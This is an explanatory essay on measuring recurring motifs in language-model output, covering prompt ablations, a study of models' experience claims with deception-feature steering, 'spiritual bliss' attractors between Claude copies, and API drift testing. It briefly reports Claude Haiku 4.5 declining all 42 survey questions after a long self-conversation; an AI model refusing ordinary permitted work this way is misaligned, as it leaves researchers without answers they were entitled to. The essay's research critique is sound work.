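The template had a similar narrowing effect in Kwon and Zou's metaphor test, where the models mostly described time as a river or a weaver. Kwon and Zou reason that the request carried essentially the same information with and without the template, so the template must have shifted the models' behaviour. They are right, but the output without a template is still not the model's original behaviour, because post-training has changed the weights either way.

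A researcher who wants to know why users see lanterns should keep the chat template, because users' requests always include it. Removing it then shows whether the habit depends on the chat format. With an open model, the researcher can run the request with the full template, including its default text, then with only the markers for user and assistant, and then with no template at all. If the lanterns disappear when only the default text is removed, that text was probably the cue. If they disappear only when the markers are removed too, the motif is more likely part of how the model has learned to behave as an assistant.

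### Asking models about experience

Language models' first-person claims of having experiences are especially sensitive to wording. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) investigated whether such claims become more common after an instruction to attend to attention itself. They did not set out to show whether models are conscious.

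The researchers told the model to "focus on any focus itself", to stay with "the present state", to feed its output back into its input, and not to drift into abstract, third-person explanation. They call this instruction an induction. After the model wrote a continuation, they asked it about the current state of the interaction: "what, if anything, is the direct subjective experience?" Another model read the answer and decided whether it reported an experience.

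Berg and colleagues used three control conditions. One replaced the induction with a similarly worded request to write a history of the Roman empire, another asked for ideas about consciousness "as a concept", and the zero-shot condition gave the model only the final question. They ran each condition 50 times on each of seven models. The table gives the percentage of answers that the judging model classified as reports of experience.

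| Model | Roman history | Ideas about consciousness | Zero-shot | Self-referential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 82% | 22% | 100% | 100% |

For the first six models, 281 of 300 answers after the induction reported an experience, compared with one of 900 in the control conditions. Neither chance nor the final question alone can explain this difference, because the question was the same in every condition and the gap is too large to be chance. However, the question did contain the words "direct", "subjective" and "experience", so every model saw them before answering.

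Claude 4 Opus, by contrast, reached 100 per cent with no induction, so the final question alone was enough to produce that rate and the induction could not increase it. Berg and colleagues suggest that an explicit mention of consciousness triggers disclaimers the model learned in training, which would explain the lower figure after the request for ideas about consciousness.

The paper prints a sample answer from the zero-shot condition in which Claude 4 Opus writes that it "cannot identify a clear subjective experience", yet the table counts all 50 answers in that condition as reports. Either the sample is not from those trials or the judge sometimes mistook uncertainty for a report. Berg and colleagues checked that the judge gave stable results, but a judge that made the same mistake every time would also pass that check. People who did not know which condition each answer came from could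 settle this by reading a random selection of the answers.

### What the controls did not match

Only the induction bans abstract, third-person explanation. A typical denial, such as "As an AI language model, I do not have direct subjective experience", is that kind of explanation, and the judge had instructions to score purely intellectual answers as zero. The induction therefore discouraged the kind of answer that counted as a denial, while the request for ideas about consciousness "as a concept" encouraged it.

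Berg and colleagues argue that if an association between self-reference and consciousness were responsible, the prompt about consciousness should have had a similar effect. It didn't, which rules out the simplest version of that explanation, in which any mention of consciousness leads a model to claim it is conscious. But an instruction to stay in the present and observe one's attention resembles the opening of a meditation exercise, and people who write about meditation describe what they feel, while a request for concepts is more like the opening of a philosophy essay. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that models might be drawing on human introspective writing in this way.

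The researchers also tried five wordings of the induction, with 20 trials per wording on each model, and rates stayed high, so the effect does not depend on one exact sentence. However, all five told the model to avoid abstract or third-person writing, and all concerned focus, attention, awareness or observation. One is labeled "Meditative Focus". Paraphrases keep the meaning of a prompt, so they cannot show which part of the meaning matters.

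A closer control would keep nearly all the wording and remove only the self-reference. It could ask the model to focus on a stone, stay with the stone's present state and avoid abstract or third-person explanation. If models then claimed experiences as often as they do with the original prompt, the style of the instruction would be enough to explain the claims. If the claims fell to near zero, Berg and colleagues would have much better evidence that the claims depend on the model attending to its own attention.

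### Similar adjectives from different models

In a third experiment, the researchers looked for similarities between models. After each induction, they asked for exactly five adjectives describing "any current state", about 20 times per model. They converted each set of adjectives into numbers representing its meaning and measured the cosine similarity of every pair of sets, which is 1 for identical sets. The average was 0.657 after the self-referential prompt, 0.628 after the history prompt, 0.603 with no induction and 0.587 after the prompt about consciousness.

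The prompts supplied many of the adjectives that Berg and colleagues interpret as a sign of different models converging on a shared state. They add that such convergence is hard to explain as roleplay, since companies train their models separately. The paper prints one sample set per model for each condition. After the self-referential prompt, 14 of the 35 adjectives share a root with a word in that prompt, and six of the seven models chose "present". After the history prompt, 18 of the 35 share a root with a word in the prompt, including "informative", "historical" and "focused".

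The two conditions whose prompts contained the most usable adjectives also had the highest similarity. Copying from the prompt could therefore explain much of the pattern, though a few sample sets cannot show how much. A simple check would be to remove every adjective that echoes the prompt and recalculate the averages. Words that the prompt did not supply are more interesting as possible motifs. For example, "quiet alertness" appears in sample answers from both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the paper gives no count.

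The p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵ for the comparison with the history prompt is also misleading, because the test treats 9,591 pairs as independent observations. Those pairs come from only 139 sets of adjectives, and each set appears in 138 pairs. About one pair in seven compares a model with itself, so the average mixes similarity within models and similarity between models.

### Roleplay, steering and paradoxes

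The most common objection to such findings is that the model is playing a role. *Do LLMs agree with themselves about consciousness*, a post on LessWrong, raises this objection to the study, noting that language models can readily adopt fictional roles. Berg and colleagues had anticipated it with an experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's activations into features that people can label, and chose features with labels related to deception and roleplay. After the induction, they asked the model whether it was conscious. It said yes in 96 per cent of trials when they suppressed these features and 16 per cent when they amplified them. They argue that if the claims of consciousness were roleplay, amplifying the roleplay features should have made those claims more frequent.

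That reply depends on the features being labelled accurately. A feature labelled "deception" may also affect how confident or brief an answer is, and many of the affirmative answers were only a few words long. On a general test of truthfulness, the model's answers were 44 per cent accurate when the researchers suppressed the features and 20 per cent accurate when they amplified them. This supports the researchers' reading, but comparing two altered versions of the model does not show whether suppression made it more honest or amplification made it less so.

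After the control prompts, the model never claimed to be conscious, whichever way the researchers steered it. After the induction prompt, steering the model's activations changed the rate of such claims from 16 to 96 per cent. With the features suppressed, replacing the induction prompt with a control prompt lowered the rate from 96 per cent to zero. Neither the prompt nor the internal setting was enough by itself. The zero rate after the control prompts also means that suppressing the features did not simply make the model say yes to everything.

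Berg and colleagues respond similarly to the suggestion that their steering only suppressed trained denials of being conscious. The same steering produced little or no systematic increase in violent, sexual or other content that post-training discourages. They accept that they cannot rule out a partial effect without testing models that never learned to make such denials.

The final experiment gave the models 50 paradoxical tasks, such as proving that 1 + 1 = 3 while admitting that it is false, and asked them to reflect on "any internal sense of conflict or dissonance". Answers after the self-referential induction scored higher for introspection than those in any control condition. The researchers say the induced state carried over to a new task. But the induction was still in the context, and its instruction to observe the present moment would naturally influence a later reflection. The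 condition with no induction had the second-highest scores, so part of the large gap between the self-referential induction and the history prompt came from the history prompt lowering scores.

### Later tests of self-description

Later studies have changed the models, the questions or the framing, so they are informative about wording but poor as exact replications. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) reused one of Berg's inductions as a variation on its main tests. For each model, the researchers generated one continuation of the induction and placed it before every question, whereas Berg and colleagues drew a new continuation each time. Using a single continuation keeps the context constant, but it may happen to be more or less suggestive than others.

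The study used yes-or-no questions and reversed some of them, for example by asking whether the model had only behaviour and no experience. This is a useful control because a model that tends to agree would claim experience under one wording and deny it under the other. The study's negative conclusion concerns small models, so it does not directly contradict results from much larger ones.

*When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) asked models to examine their own processing repeatedly and explicitly allowed them to produce nothing. It also varied the framing, and when a deflationary version played down the idea that there was anything to find, several runs became almost empty and ended in words such as "nothing" and "absence". Allowing models to produce nothing reduces the pressure to invent an answer, but those endings still depend on the prompt as much as a report of quiet alertness would.

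Self-reports can also vary a great deal even when the rate of claims is high. *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (2026) compared repeated answers to the same question and found self-reports after an induction less stable than answers to philosophical puzzles or factual questions. A model could affirm experience in all 50 trials and describe it differently in each. A researcher who calls this a motif should say whether the claim or the description recurs.

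### Changing a prompt in steps

A tester can examine an ordinary request the same way, by changing one thing at a time and counting how often the motif appears after each change. Suppose the lantern user has been asking for "a bedtime story about a child who walks home at night. Keep it warm and gentle." She runs each version in 100 fresh sessions, with the following hypothetical results.

| Version of the request | Stories with a lantern |
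|---|---|
| Original | 30 of 100 |
| "Keep it warm and gentle" deleted | 14 of 100 |
| "Keep it brisk and funny" in its place | 12 of 100 |
| Twenty paraphrases without a tone instruction, five stories each | 13 of 100 |
| New task: a poem for a colleague's retirement | 2 of 100 |

The researcher begins by deleting the words she suspects of causing the motif. A fall in the motif's frequency from 30 to 14 would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time if the deletion had no effect. But the deletion also shortens the prompt and removes an instruction about tone, and either change could cause the fall.

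Replacing the words with others of the same length and grammar avoids that problem. With "brisk and funny" as the substitute, the rate stays low, so the gentle tone encouraged lanterns, rather than the mere presence of a tone instruction. She should choose the substitute before seeing any results and preferably try several, because every replacement has its own associations.

She then has other people paraphrase the prompt, ideally people who do not know which motif she is counting, to test whether the remaining 13 or 14 per cent depends on some other detail of her phrasing. She should look at the count for each wording as well as the total, since 13 lanterns spread over ten paraphrases would mean something different from 13 concentrated in three.

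All the paraphrases still describe a child walking home at night, so the researcher also has to change the task. Lanterns almost vanish in the retirement poems, so the model uses them mainly in bedtime stories, or perhaps in night scenes. A bedtime story set at noon would help separate those two explanations. Whether 13 per cent is too many depends on how often lanterns appear in human stories about walking home at night.

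Deleting words one at a time can miss a cue that appears twice. If either "night" or "bedtime" is enough to suggest a lantern, removing just one leaves the rate of lanterns unchanged, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither word matters. She should also try removing both. If the rate falls only then, either word was enough to sustain it.

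## Long conversations between copies of a model

To study how motifs develop over many turns, researchers connect two copies of a model and let them exchange messages without a human. After the first reply, a model's context also includes its own earlier words, which can make related words more likely, just as a user's wording can. Rewording the prompt changes only the text before that reply.

### How the design works

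Both copies have the same weights, but each has its own context. The researcher supplies an instruction and sometimes an opening message, and software passes each reply to the other copy as a user message. No person steers the conversation, so this design avoids one user bringing the same interests to every session.

A long conversation between copies of a model can reveal a tendency too weak to notice in a single answer, but it can also turn a trivial tendency into the main theme. If each message contains 5 per cent more spiritual language than the one before, the sixtieth will contain about 18 times as much as the first (1.05⁵⁹ ≈ 18). If each contains 5 per cent less, the sixtieth will contain about a twentieth as much. Real conversations are not this regular, but a small difference in how a model responds to its own style could decide whether a theme takes over or disappears.

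Repetition within a conversation is weak evidence of a general habit. When Anthropic repeatedly sent Claude Mythos Preview the word "hi", the model often wrote serial stories. One featured two ducks, an orchestra and a shelf of prime numbers with names like Gerald and Maureen, and another featured a golden retriever in a necktie. The user supplied no characters, but once the model had invented Gerald, his name was in the context for every later reply. Fifty mentions of Gerald in that conversation would count as one case of the model choosing the name. Researchers should count the conversations in which a motif appears rather than its total number of uses.

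### Claude Opus 4 and "spiritual bliss"

In its system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic describes connecting two copies of the model and giving them instructions such as "You have complete freedom" and "Feel free to pursue whatever you want". In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies quickly began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had moved to themes such as cosmic unity, often including Sanskrit, emoji or nearly blank messages.

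Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An *attractor state* is a theme or style that long conversations tend to settle into from different starting points. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the person who set up the experiments recalls that basically all the conversations followed the same path, though they differed in flavour and in exactly where they ended.

Anthropic also counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in all 200, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in 199. "Every" also appeared in all 200, but it would in almost any long conversation, so the result for "eternal" is more informative.

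One conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 spiral emoji, and 167 conversations contained none. The average of 15 per conversation could therefore mislead readers into thinking the model used them habitually.

The early and late stages may have different causes. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual language, emoji and silence. The late stage therefore seems to depend on the copies having to keep sending messages after the conversation has reached a natural end. The discussion of consciousness needs another explanation, because it appeared in the first few messages, before repetition could have had much effect.

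The set-up may have suggested that subject. In Anthropic's sample conversation, the first copy opens by saying that it is interesting to be connected with another AI model. Its partner had not yet written anything, so the instructions must have indicated that the partner was an AI. Their own nature is an obvious topic for two AI systems that know they are talking to each other and have no task.

Opus 4 also reached the spiritual state when it had a specific task or role instead of an open-ended instruction. Anthropic found this in about 13 per cent of automated safety evaluations, within 50 turns. One conversation began with plans for a criminal network and ended with "The gateless gate stands open", a phrase that echoes Zen Buddhism. The assigned task gave the model no obvious reason to write this, so the result is good evidence of a tendency in Opus 4.

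The open-ended setting still seems to matter a great deal, because most of those conversations reached spiritual themes in only 30 turns. The comparison is imperfect because the model was talking to an auditor in the evaluation that Anthropic quotes, and tests of alignment and corrigibility (whether a model accepts correction) may also raise questions about what an AI is. Anthropic gives the 13 per cent as an approximate rate and does not state the number of evaluations.

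The state appears to have been rare in ordinary use. Anthropic screened 250,000 user conversations with an earlier snapshot of Opus 4 and found 1,787 in which the model expressed extreme happiness. About 69 of these were excited philosophical discussions of consciousness, or roughly one in every 3,600 conversations screened. The screen would have missed calmer discussions, so consciousness may have come up more often than that. Still, the result suggests that a theme can dominate conversations between copies of a model while most users never encounter it.

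### Later Claude models

For the Mythos Preview system card in April 2026, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several Claude models. The instructions were different phrasings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

Consciousness was the main topic in 72 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5 per cent of those by Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The most common main topic was the conversation itself for Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 per cent), the performative side of the exchange for Opus 4.6 (46 per cent) and uncertainty for Mythos Preview (50 per cent).

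Later models also ended their conversations differently. Conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 ended in what Anthropic classed as spiritual bliss 32 per cent of the time, with affirmations in capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Anthropic found no such endings in models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Copies of Sonnet 4.6 instead finished by exchanging single emoji in 66 per cent of conversations, and copies of Opus 4.6 did so in 57 per cent.

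Emoji almost vanished in Opus 4.5 but dominated the endings of conversations in the next Opus model, so the move away from them was not steady. Opus 4.5 used an average of 0.2 emoji per conversation, or about 40 across all 200, so at least 160 of its conversations contained none.

Every model received the same kind of instruction, so the wording alone cannot explain these differences. Changes in training are the most likely cause. But all the phrasings gave the model freedom and no task, so comparing them cannot show how much the freedom or the lack of a task contributed. The paraphrased instructions in Berg and colleagues' study of reported experience had the same limitation.

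The fall from 72 per cent to under 5 per cent is also partly due to Anthropic counting consciousness and uncertainty as separate topics. Mythos Preview most often began by asking what its partner's experience was like, and the uncertainty it discussed was about its own experience. A single category for an AI's inner life might have shown the same broad motif in both generations.

In 55 per cent of conversations between two copies of Mythos Preview, they ended up talking coherently but in circles about being unable to end the conversation. The experiment's design helped create this motif, because each copy had to keep replying after both had said goodbye. But Anthropic also noticed that Mythos Preview tends to wind down conversations sooner than users expect, so the experiment probably exaggerated a real habit.

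### Debates about zoos and the death penalty

In an open-ended conversation, the model determines both the subject and the style, so the two are hard to separate. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) instead assigned 20 controversial topics, including zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty. They told one copy of a model that it believed one side of the argument and the other copy that it believed the opposite. The two then debated for 20 turns, starting from a neutral statement about the topic. Eight models debated copies of themselves this way, though Claude Opus 4.5 debated for only ten turns because of its cost.

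The researchers converted each reply e into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content and style. They then subtracted the average of all replies on the same topic:

x = e − (average of e for that topic)

Replies about zoos resemble each other whichever model wrote them, because they all mention animals. Subtracting what replies on a topic have in common leaves differences that reflect the model, its role and the stage of the debate. It cannot remove a model's own approach to a particular topic.

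In plots of the results, the debates started close together and gradually separated by model. To measure how distinct the final replies were, Ko and Geiping calculated a basin separation score for each model A:

S(A) = d²(A, B) / W(A)

W(A) is the average squared distance between A's final replies and their centre, and d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between a final reply from A and one from B, where B is the model for which that average is smallest. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 to mean that a model's debates end in a region separate from those of other models.

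But the score can never be less than 1, because it is d²(A, B) divided by W(A), and d²(A, B) equals W(A) plus the average squared distance of B's replies from A's centre. Scores above 1 are therefore not evidence that the models differ. For example, if A's final replies lie at −1 and 1 on a line and B's lie at the same two points, W(A) is 1 and the four squared distances between the two sets are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2. The score is then 2, although the two models' endings are identical.

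Ko and Geiping also tested whether final replies cluster by model or by topic. They used a silhouette score, which compares how close each reply is to others in its own group with how close it is to the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap heavily. The average was 0.066 when they grouped replies by model and −0.032 when they grouped them by topic. Grouping by model scored higher than random groupings (p < 0.001), so the models tend to end their debates differently, but the difference is small.

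For five of the eight models, final replies also varied more across topics than first replies did, so most of the models did not settle into a narrow range of endings. Replies from Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 became less varied. Ko and Geiping describe the regions as broad and "attractor-like", which is more accurate than describing a single endpoint that every debate reaches.

They used several controls to rule out other explanations for the pattern:

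| Control | What it helps to exclude | What could still contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting each topic's average | Similarity caused by the subject alone | A model's own approach to a topic |
| Giving both copies a neutral "discussant" role | A pattern caused by the assigned sides | The instruction to write for a "vibrant online discussion forum" |
| Repeating selected debates with three random seeds | One unusual run | Variation in debates that were not repeated |
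| Using a second program to convert replies into numbers | A quirk of the first program | Biases that both programs share |
| Pairing different models | A style that depends only on the debate format | Influence from the partner's wording |

The models still separated when they had neutral roles, and the repeated debates ended in similar regions. The evidence for both findings is mainly visual, so it is hard to tell how much either control changed the result.

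For the pairs of different models, the researchers calculated how far each model moved towards its partner. A value of 0 means the model ended where it had with its own copy, and 1 means it ended where its partner usually did. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Some movement would appear even if the partner had no effect, because a model whose first debate ended unusually far from the partner's would probably end closer if the debate were run again. The difference between the two models is therefore more informative than the fact that both moved.

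Models also picked up specific habits from their partners. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and its partners did this more with Haiku than with copies of themselves. A motif in one model's messages can therefore start with the other model. Researchers who find a motif in a conversation between different models need to check which one used it first, just as they would check whether a user had introduced it.

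The debates also became friendlier, even though the two sides had instructions to disagree. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement averaged 0.28 in the opening turns and 0.69 in the last ones. Positive sentiment rose from 0.16 to 0.48. The change resembles the gratitude in Claude Opus 4's conversations, although these debaters had a set topic and no instruction to explore freely. Growing warmth may therefore be common in long exchanges between assistants, while talk of cosmic unity seems to require additional conditions.

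### Looking for bliss with a scale made for it

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) revisited open-ended conversations between two copies of a model. The researchers told the copies that each was an AI agent talking to another and that they had "complete freedom" to explore any topic. They ran five conversations with each of seven models, and each conversation opened with "Hello!" and continued for 60 messages.

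The researchers reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B settled into spiritual bliss, while Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. There were only five conversations per model, so even if all five reached bliss, the true rate could be as low as 55 per cent, by the calculation used earlier for empty samples.

A larger problem is the coding scheme, which the researchers adapted from *Mapping Claude’s Spiritual Bliss Attractor*, an earlier description of the phenomenon. It divides conversations into six phases: initialisation, reflection on the interaction, philosophy, gratitude, spiritual convergence and symbolic compression. The last two count as bliss. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the models in the experiment. The researchers asked it which phase each conversation had reached, using a prompt that named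 the "Spiritual Bliss Attractor" and described conversations between AIs as tending towards it.

This scheme makes bliss easier to find because the judge knows what the researchers are looking for and must place every conversation on a scale that leads to bliss. Two models that run out of things to say may exchange shorter and shorter farewells, which can look like symbolic compression, the final phase on the scale. To guard against this, Lopez-Sola and colleagues accepted that phase only if the conversation had already spent some time in the gratitude phase or beyond. But polite conversations often include thanks before the goodbye, so a long farewell could still pass the check.

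The scheme can also miss other motifs. In one Grok conversation, message after message began "Let's stay inside the flood docket and watch", then described another development in an invented court case. The pattern is obvious to a reader, but the judge placed the conversation in phase 1, initialisation. Lopez-Sola and colleagues conclude that conversations outside the bliss phases do not settle at a fixed point, but that conclusion depends on measuring movement along a scale designed around bliss.

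At least some of the spiritual language is in the conversations themselves. A sample from DeepSeek refers to a truth resting "in the silence that cradles everything", and the judge placed many other conversations in earlier phases. The judge's labels are less certain for borderline endings. Lopez-Sola and colleagues count Claude Sonnet 4.5 as reaching bliss, but Anthropic reports that bliss disappeared from its models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Sonnet's sample conversation ends with "peaceful silence and deep recognition", which fits the phase descriptions used by Lopez-Sola and colleagues but not Anthropic's description of capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. The two results may differ mainly because the two groups define bliss differently.

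A fairer test would have people describe the endings in their own words, without knowing which model wrote them or what the hypothesis was. They could then group similar endings, and the researchers could check whether a spiritual category emerged. Including ordinary farewells between people would show how often the scheme misclassifies them as bliss.

### Why the conversations drift

One explanation is that the exchange amplifies a small bias. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares this to having an AI copy an image repeatedly until it becomes a caricature. In Ko and Geiping's summary of the argument, each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies. This account fits the absence of a spiritual stage in Opus 4's shorter conversations and the growing agreement in the debates. Ko and Geiping also cite an experiment in which a model repeatedly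 paraphrased a text and eventually alternated between two versions, so feedback can produce a stable pattern without any conversation about AI.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues found an example of a model's earlier text changing its later behavior. After a long conversation with a copy of itself, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined all 42 questions in a survey about its view of the world, saying that the conversation had established how little it could know about its own nature. Without the conversation in its context, it answered all 42. Amplification can explain how a theme grows, but not why the theme is spiritual in one model and a court case in another.

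That choice could come from the assistant character that post-training creates. Ko and Geiping discuss the blogger Nostalgebraist's argument that this character is underspecified, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training. Without a user to help, a warm and curious assistant might keep being warm and curious until the conversation contained little else. The topics and endings changed between Claude generations while the instructions stayed similar, which supports an influence from training. Anthropic says it did not intentionally train Opus 4 towards spiritual bliss, but training can produce a habit by accident, as it did with OpenAI's goblins.

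These results do not show that the motif comes from the assistant character rather than from the pretraining text. Researchers could test this by running the same conversations with a base model and its post-trained version. The base model would need a plain transcript in place of the chat template, so the two sets of conversations would also differ in format.

The theme could also come from the open-ended setting. Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek by keeping the instruction the same and replacing "Hello!" with an arithmetic problem. All five conversations that began with "Hello!" reached bliss, and none of the three that began with arithmetic did. If the opening made no difference, the chance of this split would be 1 in 56. In two further conversations, the instructions gave both copies the role of a tax accountant or of someone who helped clients evade tax, and neither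 reached bliss.

The instruction to explore freely was therefore not enough to produce bliss in DeepSeek, and the safety evaluations suggest that it was not necessary in Opus 4. The importance of the setting may vary between models. The explanations are also compatible, because an opening can make a subject likely, training can determine how the model approaches it, and repetition can make that approach more extreme.

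A researcher could separate these effects by changing one part of the conversation at a time. The researcher could tell some copies that their partner is a human gardener instead of an AI, which would remove the most obvious reason to discuss machine consciousness. Other copies could receive only the latest message. If spiritual endings became much rarer with the shorter context, accumulated text would be an important cause. If they remained common, each message might still be passing the theme on, so the researcher could next replace the partner's replies with messages from unrelated conversations. If the theme still kept returning, that would be much stronger evidence of a tendency in the model.

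## Repeating a test at different times

Repeating a test on another date can expose temporary causes of a motif, such as a server fault, but the delay doesn't change the model. If the weights, context and settings stay the same, the rate at which lanterns appear can't change between March and September, so a real change in the rate means something other than the date has changed.

If a motif appears at the same rate in both tests, the result rules out only causes that would have gone away in the meantime. A system prompt that causes the motif, for example, will still cause it a year later if the operator has left the prompt in place. If a researcher runs a downloaded model at temperature zero and changes nothing between runs, the second run may reproduce the first story word for word, which adds no evidence about the motif.

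Testing a later version instead shows whether a habit survived retraining. Examples include OpenAI's counts of "goblin" across releases and comparisons of how conversations between copies of Claude end in different versions. A well-known 2023 study by researchers at Stanford and Berkeley compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to CIO Dive, it found that both models had become significantly worse at some tasks. The study showed that updates can change a model's behaviour, but people sometimes misremember it as evidence that an unchanged model gets worse over time.

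### Identical requests, different answers

Before interpreting a change between two dates, a researcher needs to know how much the output varies when nothing has changed. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent the same prompts 20 or 30 times each to GPT-4o mini, through the API, and to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model run locally. The prompts fell into five categories: vague requests for summaries, vague requests for advice, light constraints such as a three-line haiku, style instructions, and hard constraints such as an exact number of sentences. The table gives the number of different answers divided by the number of runs, averaged over the prompts.

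| Setting | GPT-4o mini, API | Llama, local |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0, same prompt | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Temperature 0, slightly reworded prompts | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Temperature 0.7, same prompt | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The first figure, 0.24, means that GPT-4o mini gave about seven different answers in 30 runs. Nicholson takes it to mean that the model gives a different output about a quarter of the time, but the measure doesn't show that. Even 30 identical answers would score 0.03. With seven different answers, two runs picked at random would match 63 per cent of the time if 24 runs agreed and the other six each gave a unique answer, but only 11 per cent of the time if the seven answers were about equally common.

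The local result is also puzzling, because Nicholson ran that model on one processor with one request at a time, which should remove the usual cause of variation at temperature zero. Nicholson calls the model Llama 3.1 in some places and a Llama 3 base model in another, and promises to release the data later. The result at temperature 0.7 is less surprising but more useful here, since nearly every answer was new and a researcher can therefore only compare rates between dates. Suppose 30 of 100 stories contain a lantern in March and 22 of 100 in September. A gap at least that wide would arise by chance roughly one time in five.

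Even at temperature zero, answers can differ because of rounding errors caused by batching. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load, which determines batch size. The company asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, the modified software took at least 60 per cent longer. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), this fix is starting to appear in the software that companies use to run models.

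Hardware can also change a model's output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, varied the type of processor, the number of processors and the batch size. In one of their examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent in one set-up, but in another it gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. The two answers differed from that token on. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones almost eliminated such differences.

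Such errors also affect ordinary sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that a token's probability varies noticeably between runs when it lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when it is close to 0 or 1. The errors are therefore less likely to change a word that the model was almost certain to write than one with close alternatives. As with batching, though, they should add noise rather than make lanterns more likely on one date.

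### Has the model behind the name changed?

Providers commonly give each release a dated identifier (a *pinned version*), such as gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, and also offer a shorter name (an *alias*) that they can redirect to a newer release. A researcher who calls an alias in March and again in September may test two different models without changing any code. Using the pinned version avoids this for as long as the provider keeps it available.

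A pinned model name should fix the weights, but the provider can still change the hidden instructions, the sampling software or the hardware, sometimes by accident. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that Anthropic's server bugs in 2025 went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

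Researchers can look for such changes from outside. In *model equality testing*, they collect answers to the same prompts from two sources and test whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured the distance between two sets of answers as

D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are two answers from the first source, b and b′ are two answers from the second source to the same prompt, E is the average, and k is the number of positions where two answers have the same token. Suppose two March answers match at six positions on average, and so do two September answers, but a March answer and a September answer match at four. Then D is 6 + 6 − 2 × 4, or 4. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about six and D would be close to zero.

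To decide whether 4 is large, the researcher shuffles the dates among the answers many times and recalculates D each time. If the real value exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation. In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent for changes such as watermarking and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save money).

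Gao and colleagues then compared 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models with the weights that Meta had published, and found that 11 differed. In one example, the researchers asked for a continuation of a paragraph about a book of interviews with horror and science-fiction film-makers. All three answers from Perplexity's service printed in the paper gave the publisher and date as St. Martin's Press, 1988. Of the three from Meta's weights, one gave Pocket Books, 1981, another gave St. Martin's Press, 1990, and the third gave no publisher. Three answers are very few, but the example fits the researchers' suggestion that Perplexity's version was less varied. Someone who used only that service might have attributed the repeated publisher to Llama rather than to the service.

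Later work found the method less dependable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test detected quantisation in smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time, and differences in serving software could make one model look like two different ones. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that uses ordinary-looking prompts, so that a dishonest provider can't recognise them and send them to a better model. This test needs a reference model that the researcher can run freely, which rules out closed models such as Claude.

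When a test is repeated later, the reference can be the answers that the same API gave on the first date. Chauvin and colleagues make this monitoring cheaper by searching for prompts on which two first tokens are almost tied for most likely. They send random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one first token. A tiny change in the model will usually break the tie, and the model then gives the same first token every time. They tried the method on 131 services from 34 providers and estimated that it costs a thirtieth as much as comparable tests.

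A test this sensitive can detect changes that don't affect how often lanterns appear, and it may miss a small change that does. So the researcher still has to count the lanterns on both dates. If the counts differ, the equality test helps explain why, because a shift across many unrelated prompts suggests that the provider changed something general.

### The date in the prompt

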